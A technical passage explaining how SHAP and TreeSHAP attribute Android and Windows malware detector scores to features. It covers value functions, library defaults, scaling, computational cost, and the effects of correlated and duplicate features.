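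Suppose that a leaf with value $u$ requires $a$ features to be known and $c$ to be unknown. As features are revealed in a random order, the leaf comes into play when the last of the $a$ features is revealed, provided that none of the $c$ has been revealed yet. It drops out again when the first of the $c$ features is revealed. The contributions from this leaf are therefore

$$+\,u\,\frac{(a-1)!\,c!}{(a+c)!} \quad\text{for each of the } a, \qquad -\,u\,\frac{a!\,(c-1)!}{(a+c)!} \quad\text{for each of the } c$$

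Compare the example app with a background app that has neither $S$ nor $B$. The 0.9 leaf requires both to be known and gives 0.45 to each. The 0.5 leaf requires $S$ known and $B$ unknown, which adds 0.25 to $S$ and takes 0.25 from $B$. The 0.1 leaf requires $S$ unknown and takes 0.1 from it. In total, $S$ gets 0.60 and $B$ gets 0.20. The other comparisons work in the same way:

| Background app | Number | $\phi_S$ | $\phi_B$ |
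|---|---|---|---|
| $S = 1$, $B = 1$ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| $S = 1$, $B = 0$ | 10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| $S = 0$, $B = 1$ | 8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| $S = 0$, $B = 0$ | 72 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Average | | 0.496 | 0.184 |

With $R$ background files, the running time is on the order of $TRL$. It has no depth factor because a leaf's formula uses only the two counts $a$ and $c$. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background files.

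### The same function, written with $B$ first

TreeSHAP explains the example app as follows under the original tree and under the equivalent tree that tests $B$ first:

| Method | $S$-first tree: $S$, $B$ | $B$-first tree: $S$, $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path contributions | +0.480, +0.200 | +0.356, +0.324 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | +0.560, +0.120 | +0.354, +0.326 |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | +0.496, +0.184 | +0.496, +0.184 |

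The interventional values can't change, because they depend only on the tree's outputs for complete files, which are the same for both trees. The path-dependent values do change, and in this example they change by more than the path contributions do, even though they average over all orders of the features. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) also note in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that path-dependent values can differ between equivalent trees.

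The cause is the branch weights. In the $S$-first tree, the only node that tests $B$ contains apps with the SMS permission, half of which start at boot. The algorithm applies that proportion to every app, because the tree has no counts of $B$ among the other 80. Its answer therefore matches that of the interventional version with an imaginary background of 10 apps with both features, 10 with only $S$, 40 with only $B$ and 40 with neither. Weighting the four rows of the last table by these counts gives exactly 0.56 and 0.12. In the real background, 8 apps have only $B$ and 72 have neither.

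The $B$-first tree uses the correct overall frequency for $B$, because it tests $B$ at the root, where 18 of 100 apps start at boot. It tests $S$ at two lower nodes, where 56% and 12% of apps have the SMS permission, compared with 20% of the whole background. So each tree uses the overall frequency for the feature at its root and subgroup frequencies for the feature below it.

For an app that starts at boot but doesn't request the SMS permission, path contributions gave $B$ either 0 or +0.324, depending on the tree, although $B$ doesn't affect that app's output. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives $B$ +0.02 or +0.162, which more than halves the gap. The interventional version gives +0.02 for both trees. This small contribution is correct because starting at boot raises the output when the SMS permission comes from one of the 20 background apps that have it. A Shapley value reflects a feature's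 effect in all these partly replaced files as well as in the file itself.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't compute the conditional rule either, although it is sometimes described that way. The 18 background apps that start at boot have a mean output of 0.544, while the $S$-first tree's value for knowing $B$ is 0.26. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that computing the true conditional values for trees is intractable in general, so no small change to the algorithm can fix this.

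### What the libraries do by default

Libraries set the value function by default, so an analyst may not notice the choice. In the Python package SHAP, the class for trees uses the interventional rule if the analyst passes a background dataset and the path-dependent rule otherwise. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) already described the use of the interventional rule when a background is passed. The functions built into XGBoost and LightGBM are path-dependent, as is the default mode of shapiq, a newer package that also computes interactions between features. Two analysts who explain the same detector's output for the same file can therefore get different contributions for the SMS permission, +0.56 and +0.496, only because one supplied a background.

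The size of the background dataset also affects the baseline. SHAP's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 random files, but *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) reports that the package uses only 100 rows of a larger dataset, without warning. If 4% of the files are malicious, 100 random rows contain about four malicious ones, give or take two, so the baseline of an accurate forest could easily be 0.02 or 0.06 instead of 0.04. Using one fixed sample and reporting its mean score avoids comparing contributions that start from different baselines.

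SHAP also has an option called "approximate", which returns path contributions under the same function name.

### Log-odds or probability

SHAP contributions are in units of probability for a scikit-learn random forest and in log-odds for boosted trees, so a contribution of 0.5 is very large for the forest but modest for the boosted trees. For a forest classifier, SHAP returns one set of contributions for each of the two classes. The sets differ only in sign, so an analyst who picks the benign class by mistake will read evidence for malware as evidence against it, and vice versa.

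Many readers would prefer probabilities in both cases. For boosted trees, converting the explanation is harder than converting the score, because the logistic function is nonlinear and the contributions from each tree no longer add up to the contributions for the whole ensemble. The choice of scale can also change which feature ranks first. Take an app with log-odds 0 and three background files. Two of them lack only feature $A$, which lowers their log-odds to −4, and the third lacks only feature $C$, which lowers its log-odds to −10. $C$ contributes more in log-odds (3.33, against 2.67 for $A$), but $A$ contributes more in probability (0.32, against 0.17 for $C$), because a file at −4 already has a probability near zero and lowering it to −10 hardly changes that probability.

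Van den Broeck and colleagues assume independent features, the easiest case, and prove that computing all of a model's Shapley values exactly is as hard as computing its mean output. One direction of the proof follows from additivity, since subtracting the contributions from the file's output leaves the mean. Computing the mean takes one pass over the weights for a linear score and one pass over the leaves for a tree or forest. But for logistic regression on the probability scale, where the output is the logistic function of a linear score, computing the mean is #P-hard even if every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Computing the Shapley values is therefore at least as hard as counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

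When the weights are very large, the logistic curve is almost a step, and the mean output is the share of feature combinations whose weights add up to more than some threshold. Computing the mean then amounts to counting those combinations.

The obstacle comes from the choice of scale. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the *odds* of a logistic regression are a product with one factor per feature, $e^{b}\prod_i e^{w_i x_i}$, and they compute exact Shapley values for such products in polynomial time. If the example's linear detector were a logistic regression, the same app, measured from an empty one, would have these contributions:

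| Scale | $S$ | $B$ | $L$ | Exact computation with many features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | +1.20 | +0.50 | −0.80 | one multiplication per feature |
| Odds | +1.60 | +0.70 | −1.22 | polynomial time |
| Probability | +0.280 | +0.114 | −0.174 | #P-hard |

With three features, the last row needs only eight outputs, but there is still no shortcut, because the effect of adding $S$ on the probability depends on which other features are known. Adding $S$ raises the probability by between 0.252 and 0.291, while it always raises the log-odds by 1.2.

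Boosted trees have the same problem, since a boosted model whose trees each have a single split on a 0/1 feature is a logistic regression. SHAP can still give contributions in probability for boosted trees, but only with the interventional rule, and Lundberg and colleagues explain that these are approximate. For each background file, the program computes exact contributions in log-odds and rescales them so that they sum to the difference in probability. In the logistic example, this gives +0.294, +0.122 and −0.196. Their sum is correct, but each is 5% to 13% too large in magnitude. An analyst who wants exact values can leave the contributions in log-odds and convert only the file's score and the baseline to probabilities.

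The hardness result applies to computing exact Shapley values in the worst case, and sampling can still give usable estimates. But for a linear detector, computing exact values for the raw score takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to accept sampling noise.

### Faster algorithms

Even with a polynomial-time algorithm, computing SHAP values for a dataset can take longer than training the model, according to *GPUTreeShap* (2020). Its method runs the calculation on graphics processors, with each path from root to leaf as a separate small task, and became part of XGBoost.

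Fast TreeSHAP and Linear TreeShap reduce the number of steps. The first version of Fast TreeSHAP does the same work with less overhead. The second removes one factor of $D$ by precomputing a table for each tree, but the size of that table grows exponentially with depth. Linear TreeShap also removes a factor of $D$, without such a table, by treating the totals on a path as the coefficients of a polynomial. Wettenstein and colleagues report that Linear TreeShap is numerically unstable.

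Their own method replaces the totals with an integral. Suppose that each feature is known with probability $p$, independently of the others. Averaging over all $p$ from 0 to 1 gives exactly the Shapley weights, so the contribution of feature $i$ from a leaf with value $u$ is

$$u\,(o_i - z_i)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \ne i}\bigl[(1-p)\,z_j + p\,o_j\bigr]\,dp$$

For $S$ at the 0.9 leaf, the integral is $\int_0^1 (0.5 + 0.5p)\,dp = 0.75$, which matches the result from unwinding. The integrand is a polynomial, so a weighted sum of its values at a few well-chosen points gives the integral exactly. The number of points needed is at most half the number of features on the path. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight points are enough to reach the precision of the computer's arithmetic even for very deep trees, so depth adds to the running time only by adding nodes.

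On twelve XGBoost models, the new method ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. The largest gains came on image data with 784 features, where explaining 1,000 images for a model with 10,000 trees took 5.6 seconds instead of 51.8. The new method also stayed accurate on trees deeper than 32 levels, where the original algorithm's rounding errors grew until the contributions no longer summed to the score. XGBoost 3.3.0 (June 17, 2026) adopted the new method as its standard implementation, and shapiq uses it in its path-dependent mode.

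WOODELF, the algorithm of Nadel and Wettenstein, mainly speeds up the interventional version. It writes each leaf as a Boolean condition, such as "$S$ known and $B$ unknown", multiplied by the leaf's value. A background file affects a leaf's calculation only through which tests on the path it passes, so all files with the same pattern of passes and failures can share one calculation, just as four rows represented 100 apps in the table above. The program counts the background files with each pattern once, then looks up the result for every file it explains. With $n$ files to explain and $m$ background files, the work grows with $n + m$ rather than $n \times m$. Replacing the counts with products of the tree's branch weights turns the same program into path-dependent TreeSHAP.

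Nadel and Wettenstein timed it on KDD Cup 1999, a dataset for detecting network intrusions, with an XGBoost model of 100 trees of depth 6. They explained about 3.0 million connections with 127 features each, against a background of 4.9 million:

| Program | Path-dependent | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP package | 51 minutes | 8 years (estimated) |
| Fast TreeSHAP, second version | 373 seconds | – |
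| PLTreeShap | – | 44 minutes |
| GPUTreeShap (graphics processor) | 7.9 seconds | 3 months (estimated) |
| WOODELF | 96 seconds | 162 seconds |
| WOODELF (graphics processor) | 3.3 seconds | 16 seconds |

The eight-year estimate comes mostly from the size of the background. The SHAP package's running time is proportional to that size, so with 100 background files the estimate falls to about an hour and a half. WOODELF is more useful when the background needs to be large enough to include rare kinds of files. It is less suited to deep trees because the work in its preparation step grows as $3^D$ with tree depth $D$, from 729 at depth 6 to about 3.5 billion at depth 20.

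### Feature sets of malware size

The number of features doesn't appear in $TLD^2$, so having 2,568 features doesn't in itself slow the computation. For the 500 trees of 64 leaves in Joyce and colleagues' LightGBM detector, one explanation would take on the order of $500 \times 64 \times 36 \approx 1.2$ million steps if the trees were balanced, with a depth of 6. At the speed Lundberg and colleagues measured in 2018, that is about a millisecond per file, and less than an hour for all 3.2 million files in EMBER2024. LightGBM's trees are usually lopsided and deeper, so each explanation could take several times longer, but an analyst looking at one alarm would not notice the difference.

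Shapley values take more computation for random forests than for boosted trees. Wright and colleagues note that the trees of a forest are typically grown deep, while boosted trees are not. Bard, Murphy and Halford (2025) faced this problem in *Elucidating the Grey Atmosphere* with a forest that predicts the density of the upper atmosphere. Even using Fast TreeSHAP to compute values in parallel, they explained only samples of 2,000 points from a dataset of 271,092.

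Drebin's features make deep trees even more likely. Most strings occur in very few apps, so a split on one often separates a handful of apps from all the rest, which need many more splits. A forest of 30 such trees, each with 2,000 leaves and a depth of 100, would need up to 600 million steps per app, or about half a second at the 2018 speed. Rounding is a bigger problem than speed, because a depth of 100 is far beyond the 32 levels at which the original algorithm became unreliable in Wettenstein and colleagues' test. The exponential tables of WOODELF and the second version of Fast TreeSHAP are infeasible at that depth. The integral method still works, and shapiq makes it available for scikit-learn forests. Another option is the interventional algorithm, which doesn't depend on depth. Sparse data make it faster, because two apps both lack most of the strings that a tree tests, so they take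 the same branch at nearly every node and the program can ignore the other branch.

Storage grows with the number of features. A list of 545,000 contributions takes about 2 megabytes at four bytes each, so explanations for the roughly 127,000 apps in Melis and colleagues' data would fill about 280 gigabytes. Nearly all of these contributions would be 0, since a feature that no tree tests is a null player. A boosted model with 500 trees of 64 leaves has 31,500 splits, so at most 31,500 features can have nonzero contributions. Saving only the nonzero entries therefore takes far less storage.

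Interactions between features take much longer to compute. A SHAP interaction value separates what two features add jointly from what each adds alone. In the interventional example, the joint effect of $S$ and $B$ is $0.90 - 0.572 - 0.26 + 0.22 = 0.288$. Each feature's contribution includes half of this, 0.144, and the rest is the feature's own effect, 0.352 for $S$ and 0.04 for $B$. An EMBER file has about 3.3 million such pairs, and computing interactions multiplies the standard algorithm's running time by the number of features. On the 784-feature image data, with the smallest of Wettenstein and colleagues' three models, TreeSHAP took 15.5 seconds to compute the interactions for 100 images but only 0.05 seconds to compute the ordinary contributions for 1,000. It didn't finish within ten minutes on the other two models, for which the integral method took 13 and 3.4 seconds. An analyst can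 therefore now compute interactions for individual alarms, though hardly for a whole collection of malware.

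## Correlated and redundant features

SMS trojans often read incoming text messages. In the Drebin data, 38.36% of malicious apps request the RECEIVE_SMS permission, compared with 2.43% of benign apps. Yet when Melis and colleagues explained a malicious app of the SmsWatcher family in 2018, this permission contributed −4.82% of the total in the linear SVM and −8.02% in the surrogate for the random forest. On their own, these negative values suggest that requesting the permission made the app look harmless.

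The same explanations include other features that are more common in malware but have negative contributions. The SmsWatcher app calls createFromPdu, a function that decodes incoming messages. It occurs in 16.19% of malware and 1.44% of benign apps, but its contribution in the SVM is −3.51%. The Plankton app has two calls that retrieve the phone's network operator. Both are over five times as common in malware as in benign apps, but one contributes +3.00% and the other −2.46%.

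### How a malware feature gets a negative weight

The frequencies compare all malicious apps with all benign ones. A weight reflects what a feature adds when the detector already has the app's other features, and this can have the opposite sign. Take 100 benign and 100 malicious apps, with invented numbers, where $S$ is the permission to send texts and $P$ is the permission to receive them:

| $S$ | $P$ | Benign apps | Malicious apps | Log-odds of malware |
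|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96 | 40 | −0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 3.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 30 | 2.30 |

$P$ occurs in 30% of the malware and only 3% of the benign apps. But three of the four benign apps that send texts also receive them, as messaging apps do, while only half of the malicious senders do. Among apps that send texts, $P$ is therefore evidence of a benign app. The linear score that reproduces the log-odds is

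$$f = 4.28\,S - 1.10\,P - 0.88$$

An app with both permissions gets +4.28 for $S$ and −1.10 for $P$. The negative sign is correct, but it means only that this app is less suspicious than one that sends texts without receiving them.

Something similar probably happened with SmsWatcher, although Melis and colleagues don't discuss it. The app also listens for SMS_RECEIVED, the system message that announces an incoming text, and this feature contributes +8.13% in the linear SVM. Android delivers that message only to apps with the RECEIVE_SMS permission, so the two features overlap heavily. Together with createFromPdu, they contribute 8.13 − 4.82 − 3.51 = −0.20%, so the three features almost cancel, although individually they look like strong evidence in opposite directions.

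Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a more extreme case, in which a feature has a large weight but no relation to the outcome. If one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. The best weights are therefore 1 and −1, even though the second sensor records none of the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*, because it removes noise from other features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* generalizes this to noise that enters the two features with strengths $d_1$ and $d_2$. To cancel the noise, the second weight must be $-d_1/d_2$ times the first, so a second sensor that records the noise only faintly needs a large weight.

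In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in the mean of one of two features. That feature has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the other has 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the uninformative feature twice the weight of the informative one.

RECEIVE_SMS is associated with malware, so it is not a pure suppressor. Its weight has the opposite sign from its correlation with the outcome, a pattern that *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* calls negative suppression.

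For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose looking at how each feature varies with the score instead. If $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the features, the quantity to read is

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w = \operatorname{Cov}[x, f(x)]$$

In the 200 invented apps, the covariance with the score is +0.81 for $S$ and +0.33 for $P$, so both signs now match the frequencies. However, these covariances describe the detector on a whole dataset and don't add up to any single file's score, so they can supplement the contributions but not replace them. Melis and colleagues' table serves much the same purpose. It lists each feature's frequency in both classes next to its contribution, which makes the odd sign of RECEIVE_SMS visible.

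### Identical columns share the weight

If two features are exact copies, a linear SVM gives them equal weights. Suppose that $R$ is a copy of $B$, the feature for starting at boot, and that the two weights have to add up to 0.5. Every way of dividing the 0.5 produces the same scores, but the training objective also penalizes the sum of squared weights. That sum is 0.25 for weights of 0.5 and 0, 1.25 for weights of 1 and −0.5, and only 0.125 for two weights of 0.25. With $m$ identical columns, each gets $1/m$ of the total. (The total itself may grow slightly, because spreading it has made it cheaper.)

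In *The Doubly Regularized Support Vector Machine*, Wang, Zhu and Zou prove a more general bound. The gap between two features' weights is at most proportional to the total difference between their columns in the training data, and this bound shrinks as the penalty gets stronger. To prove this, they replace both weights with their average and compare the possible increase in training errors with the reduction in the penalty. The result depends on the penalty using squared weights. A penalty that uses absolute values instead is the same for weights of 0.5 and 0 as for 0.25 and 0.25, and Wang and colleagues note that an SVM with this penalty tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and drop the rest.

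The bound is weak for features that differ in many files. RECEIVE_SMS occurs in 38.36% of the malware and SMS_RECEIVED in 20.08%, so their columns differ in at least 1,000 of the 5,615 malicious apps. With that many differences, the bound easily allows their weights to have opposite signs.

Drebin also has nearly identical features. It records the call sendTextMessage both as a restricted API call and as a suspicious one, and both features appear in 1.77% of benign apps and 34.73% of malware in Melis and colleagues' data. In the forest surrogate's explanation of their benign example app, the two features contribute 7.75% and 7.65% and rank fifth and sixth, but their sum of 15.40% would rank third. The surrogate has an RBF kernel, so the near-equality here comes from the gradient formula, which produces identical terms for identical columns. A property recorded by several features thus shows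 up as several small entries, and a short list can miss it. Adding up the contributions of known copies avoids this.

### The conditional value function

With Shapley values, the treatment of correlated features depends on the value function. Unlike the interventional rule, the *conditional* rule takes the known features into account when it fills in the unknown ones:

$$v(T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_T = x_T\bigr]$$

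This is the mean output over only those files that have the same values as the explained file for every feature in $T$. Chen and colleagues call it the observational rule. For the example tree and the 100 background apps, assuming that the launcher icon carries no information about $S$ or $B$, the two rules give:

| Known features | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.22 | 0.22 |
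| $S$ | 0.572 | 0.70 |
| $B$ | 0.26 | 0.544 |
| $S$ and $B$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The largest difference is in the row for $B$. Ten of the 18 apps that start at boot also request the SMS permission, so learning that an app starts at boot makes a high output much more likely. The conditional contributions are

$$\phi_S = \tfrac12(0.48) + \tfrac12(0.356) = 0.418, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac12(0.324) + \tfrac12(0.20) = 0.262$$

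$B$'s contribution is larger than its interventional value of 0.184 because it includes credit for the information $B$ provides about $S$. These values are also the averages of the path contributions in the $S$-first and $B$-first trees, since the mean at each node on the app's path is the mean output of the files that match the app on the features tested so far.

If the data also contains $R$, a copy of $B$ that the tree never splits on, then learning $R$ is as informative as learning $B$, and whichever is learned second adds no information.

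| Value function | $S$ | $B$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +0.496 | +0.184 | 0 |
| Path-dependent, $S$-first tree | +0.560 | +0.120 | 0 |
| Conditional, before adding $R$ | +0.418 | +0.262 | |
| Conditional, with $R$ | +0.397 | +0.141 | +0.141 |

Under the conditional rule, the copy gets the same credit as $B$, even though the tree never uses the copy. Adding the copy also lowers the credit for $S$ slightly, because $S$ is less likely to be the first feature revealed. With ten identical columns, each would get 0.031 and $S$ would fall to 0.367, although the detector is unchanged. Treating $B$ and its copies as one feature from the start restores the original values of 0.418 for $S$ and 0.262 for $B$.

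A feature's conditional contribution can also have a different sign from its interventional one. Measured from the mean of the 200 apps, the app with permissions to send and receive texts has interventional contributions of +2.91 for $S$ and −0.92 for $P$, and conditional contributions of +1.26 and +0.73. Every app in that table that can receive texts can also send them, so finding $P$ in an app raises its expected score, even though the formula subtracts 1.10 for it.

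### Is the model or the data being explained?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes the interventional rule, which measures how the score would change if a feature were set to its baseline value, from the conditional rule, which measures how the expected score changes when the feature is observed.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only the interventional rule explains a model. They distinguish a property of the real object from the number that someone enters into the program. Real properties may influence each other in complicated ways, but the program's output depends only on the numbers entered. Setting one input leaves the others alone, so the unknown inputs should keep their usual joint distribution. (The rule does preserve correlations among the unknown features, because it takes them all from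 the same background file. It breaks only those between known and unknown features.)

Janzing and colleagues give the example of a function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ of two bits that are always equal in the data. When both bits are 1, the conditional rule gives $x_2$ a contribution of 0.25, even though the function ignores it, and the interventional rule gives it 0. They point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule and used the interventional one only as an approximation for independent features. They consider the approximation correct and the definition wrong, and warn against attempts to "improve" SHAP with better conditional estimates.

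They also tested both rules on linear functions, using simulated data and smartphone motion sensor data. In each of 1,000 runs on the sensor data, they drew four of 561 features and fitted a linear model that predicts one from the other three. They took $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}X_j)$ as the correct contribution, where $\alpha_j$ is the feature's weight. This is already the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so the tests can't establish which rule is right. They do show how far conditional values can depart from that formula, since the interventional values came much closer to it.

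The main objection to the interventional rule is that it runs the model on impossible data. Chen and colleagues credit this objection to Frye and colleagues. For example, combining features from two Drebin apps can produce a feature vector with a used permission but no request for it, which no real app has. In EMBER, the shares of the 256 byte values in a file must add up to 1. If zeros make up 40% of one file and 0.4% of another, combining the first file's share of zeros with the second file's other shares gives a total of about 1.4.

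The training files contain no such inputs, yet the detector's outputs on them affect the interventional contributions. Suppose a detector computes the example tree's output plus $5(B - R)$. Because $R$ is a copy of $B$, this detector gives every real app the same score as the tree. The example app's interventional contributions become +4.284 for $B$ and −4.100 for $R$, while its conditional contributions don't change.

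One could argue that these large numbers describe the function correctly, since changing $B$ without changing $R$ would move the score by 5. That matters only if someone can make such a change. Nobody can when one feature is an exact copy of the other, but an attacker can often add one string to an app without adding others that usually accompany it. Decision trees somewhat limit the effect of impossible inputs, because every leaf value comes from training files and no input can push a single tree's output beyond the range of its leaves. A sum of hundreds of trees could still combine leaves that no real file reaches together.

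*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that the conditional rule requires a further model of how the features depend on each other. With Drebin's 545,000 strings, hardly any background app will match a given app on more than a few rare strings, so there are too few matches to average and the analyst has to estimate the average with that model. The contributions then depend on the second model as well as on the detector. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that the exact calculation is also intractable in general for trees.

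Credit for unused features can be useful, however. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). The conditional rule still gave BMI credit because it is correlated with the features in the model. If the omitted feature were ethnicity or gender, the same result could reveal that a model depends on it indirectly, even though for BMI it may look like an error. Chen and colleagues add that a plain correlation analysis could also find features that stand in for an omitted one.

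"True to the Model or True to the Data?" concludes that the choice between interventional and conditional contributions depends on whether the purpose is to explain the model or to learn about the data. Its loan experiment, where applicants want to know what would change the bank's decision, favoured interventional contributions. A second experiment, on learning about the data, used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The model was a Lasso, a linear regression with an absolute-value penalty, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional contribution found more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional contribution, because conditional contributions gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped.

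Changing the model worked about as well as using the conditional calculation. An elastic net, which adds a squared penalty, spreads weight across correlated features, and its interventional contributions also recovered more of the true genes. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Drebin's SVM already has the squared penalty, so it spreads weight over duplicate strings regardless of the value function.

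The interventional rule is better suited to explaining why an installed detector flagged a file, because that is a question about the model. It is less clear that the conditional rule is the right way to learn what distinguishes malware, because it describes how features are associated with the detector's score and so reflects the detector's mistakes, whereas class frequencies come directly from the labels.

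*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which sets the known features one by one and also counts their indirect effects on the output. This would suit Drebin's permissions, because a permission request would also get credit for the effect of the used permission that depends on it. However, the method requires a diagram of which features influence which others, and none exists for Drebin's half a million string features.

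Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, reject both standard rules for many purposes. They ask that a feature get a significant contribution only if it is statistically associated with the target. Among the methods they list as failing this test because they credit suppressors are SHAP with either value function, LIME, gradients and integrated gradients. In one of their examples, the suppressor $x_2$ is independent of the target $y$, and the other feature is $x_1 = y - x_2$. The best score is $x_1 + x_2$, which equals $y$. On its own, $x_2$ gives no information about the score, but together with $x_1$ it determines the score exactly, so even the conditional rule credits $x_2$.

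A large contribution from an odd feature therefore doesn't prove that the detector has learned a false association, since the feature may only be correcting another feature's contribution. An explanation of the score still needs to include such a feature, because without $x_2$ the sum in this example doesn't match the score.

### Four lemmas about malware features

Mohseni and colleagues extended this dispute to Windows malware in September 2026. They use four lemmas to argue that SHAP explains a game the analyst has set up, which need not correspond to malicious behaviour.

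The lemma about the interventional rule correctly states that if groups of features are statistically dependent, mixing groups from two files produces inputs with a different distribution from real files. It does not establish the stronger conclusion drawn from it, that the mixtures are inputs "no real executable would exhibit". In the example, $S$ and $B$ are dependent, yet all four combinations occur among the 100 apps, so mixing only changes how often each occurs. Showing that an input is impossible requires a specific constraint, such as the one on the sum of the byte shares.

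The other three lemmas concern the conditional rule:

- **Dilution.** If $m$ features all encode the same hidden factor exactly and the detector reads only one of them, each gets $1/m$ of the credit. The proof is short: whichever feature comes first in the order reveals everything, and each is first in $1/m$ of the orders.
- **Credit to unused features.** Exact copies aren't necessary. If the detector computes $g(B)$ and ignores $R$, then $R$ gets $\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B) \mid R = r] - \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr)$, which is nonzero whenever $R$ helps to predict $g(B)$.
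- **Sign reversal.** The sign of that expression depends on the data, so the same unused feature can get a positive contribution in one collection and a negative one in another.

The dilution lemma assumes there are no other features. With $S$ in the game, the copy reduced the contribution of $B$ by 46%, not 50%.

A feature's conditional contribution can reverse sign when its correlation with other features changes, even if the detector ignores the feature. Suppose a detector outputs 0.9 for apps with the SMS permission and 0.1 for the rest, 20% of apps have the permission, and half have a feature $R$ that the detector ignores. If 30% of the apps with $R$ have the permission, $R$ contributes +0.04 for an app with $R$. If only 10% do, it contributes −0.04. Interventional contributions can also reverse sign, but only for features that the detector uses. For example, the compile date of 2020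 that contributed +0.2 against a background mean of 2018 would contribute −0.2 against a mean of 2022.

Mohseni and colleagues trained LightGBM and XGBoost detectors on EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS, another set of Windows malware features. All were accurate, with areas under the ROC curve from 0.953 to 0.996 (1 is perfect). They then measured how the feature groups depend on each other. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the byte histogram, the string counts and the byte-entropy grid form a correlated cluster, as expected, since packing a file changes all three. These measurements confirm that the lemmas' assumptions hold for real files, but don't show how large the resulting errors in the contributions are.

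For EMBER-2024, Mohseni and colleagues used another measure, interaction information, which is how much information two feature groups together provide about the prediction beyond what each provides separately. The largest values, about 0.20 bits, were among the data directories, headers, digital signatures and imports. They count this as evidence against the interventional rule, but independent features can also have high interaction information. For example, one coin flip alone provides no information about whether two flips match, but both flips together determine it, and mixing flips from different pairs never produces an impossible pair. The values also can't show that EMBER-2024 differs from the older datasets, because those were assessed with a different measure.

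### The experiment with copied features

Mohseni and colleagues tested the dilution lemma only on EMBER-2018. They added exact copies of features and compared the originals' total attribution before and after. For 20 original-copy pairs under LightGBM, the originals' total fell from 4.08 to 2.061, and the copies received 2.262. The originals' loss was 49.5%, compared with the 50% that the lemma predicts for one copy each. Accuracy didn't change. They describe the detector as held fixed and conclude that credit moved to copies the detector doesn't need.

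They seem to have retrained the detector after adding the copies. They explain that additional copies "enter few or no splits" in LightGBM, and they attribute XGBoost's behaviour to its choice of splits and "tie-breaking among exact duplicates". A tree chooses splits only during training, so a detector trained without the copies couldn't split on them. "Fixed" may refer to the training settings.

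The paper doesn't name the value function used to compute these numbers, but the results narrow it down. If the detector really had stayed the same, both standard forms of TreeSHAP would have given the copies exactly zero. The conditional rule would have given each copy the same contribution as its original in every file, because the two carry the same information, but the measured totals for the copies and originals differ by about 10%.

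The results with more copies also fit the conditional rule poorly. Under the lemma, the loss should reach 80% with four copies of a feature and 99% with a hundred. Mohseni and colleagues added up to 100 copies per feature group, but the loss under LightGBM stayed between 40% and 50%, averaging 44.6%. They suggest that the trees used only a few of the copies. That explanation works if only features that the trees test receive contributions, as in standard TreeSHAP on a retrained model.

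Under XGBoost, the mean loss was 37.9% and the median 28.9%. Some feature groups lost more than 80%, while in others the originals briefly gained. Retraining explains this variation. Two identical columns offer equally good splits, so the training algorithm's tie-breaking decides which one a tree uses, and small changes can move many splits to one column or the other.

If the detector was retrained, the credit given to the copies is correct. Suppose a new forest contains two versions of the example tree, with half the trees using $B$ and half using $R$. The interventional contributions are then +0.496 for $S$ and +0.092 each for $B$ and $R$, so $B$ has lost exactly half its credit. But $R$ now affects the output. Setting it to 0 while leaving $B$ at 1 lowers the forest's output from 0.9 to 0.7. Accuracy can still be unchanged, because two detectors can give the same verdicts on real files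 while using different columns.

The 49.5% loss therefore almost certainly comes from tree training dividing its splits among duplicates, and its closeness to the lemma's 50% is a coincidence that arises because there are two columns to share the splits. The lemma follows from the definition of the conditional rule, so it needs no experiment. Measuring its effect on malware would require keeping the trained trees, adding copies only to the list of features to be explained, and estimating conditional contributions for the longer list.

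Duplicate features remain a practical problem for readers of a ranked list, however the contribution is divided among them. In the LightGBM test, the originals and copies had a combined contribution of 4.323 after the change, 6% more than the originals had before. The total for each underlying property was therefore much more stable than the individual entries, which supports summing the contributions of duplicate features before ranking them.

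## Tests of whether contributions describe the computation

Additivity alone is weak evidence that contributions describe the computation. A vector that gives a nonzero contribution only to the launcher icon, which the example tree never tests, can still have the right sum. A stricter check is to remove one feature from the file, run the detector again and compare the change in score with that feature's contribution.

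For the linear detector, a feature's contribution always matches the drop in score from removing it, because both equal exactly the feature's weight times its value. The drops also add up, so removing all three features from the example app lowers its score by 0.9, the sum of their contributions.

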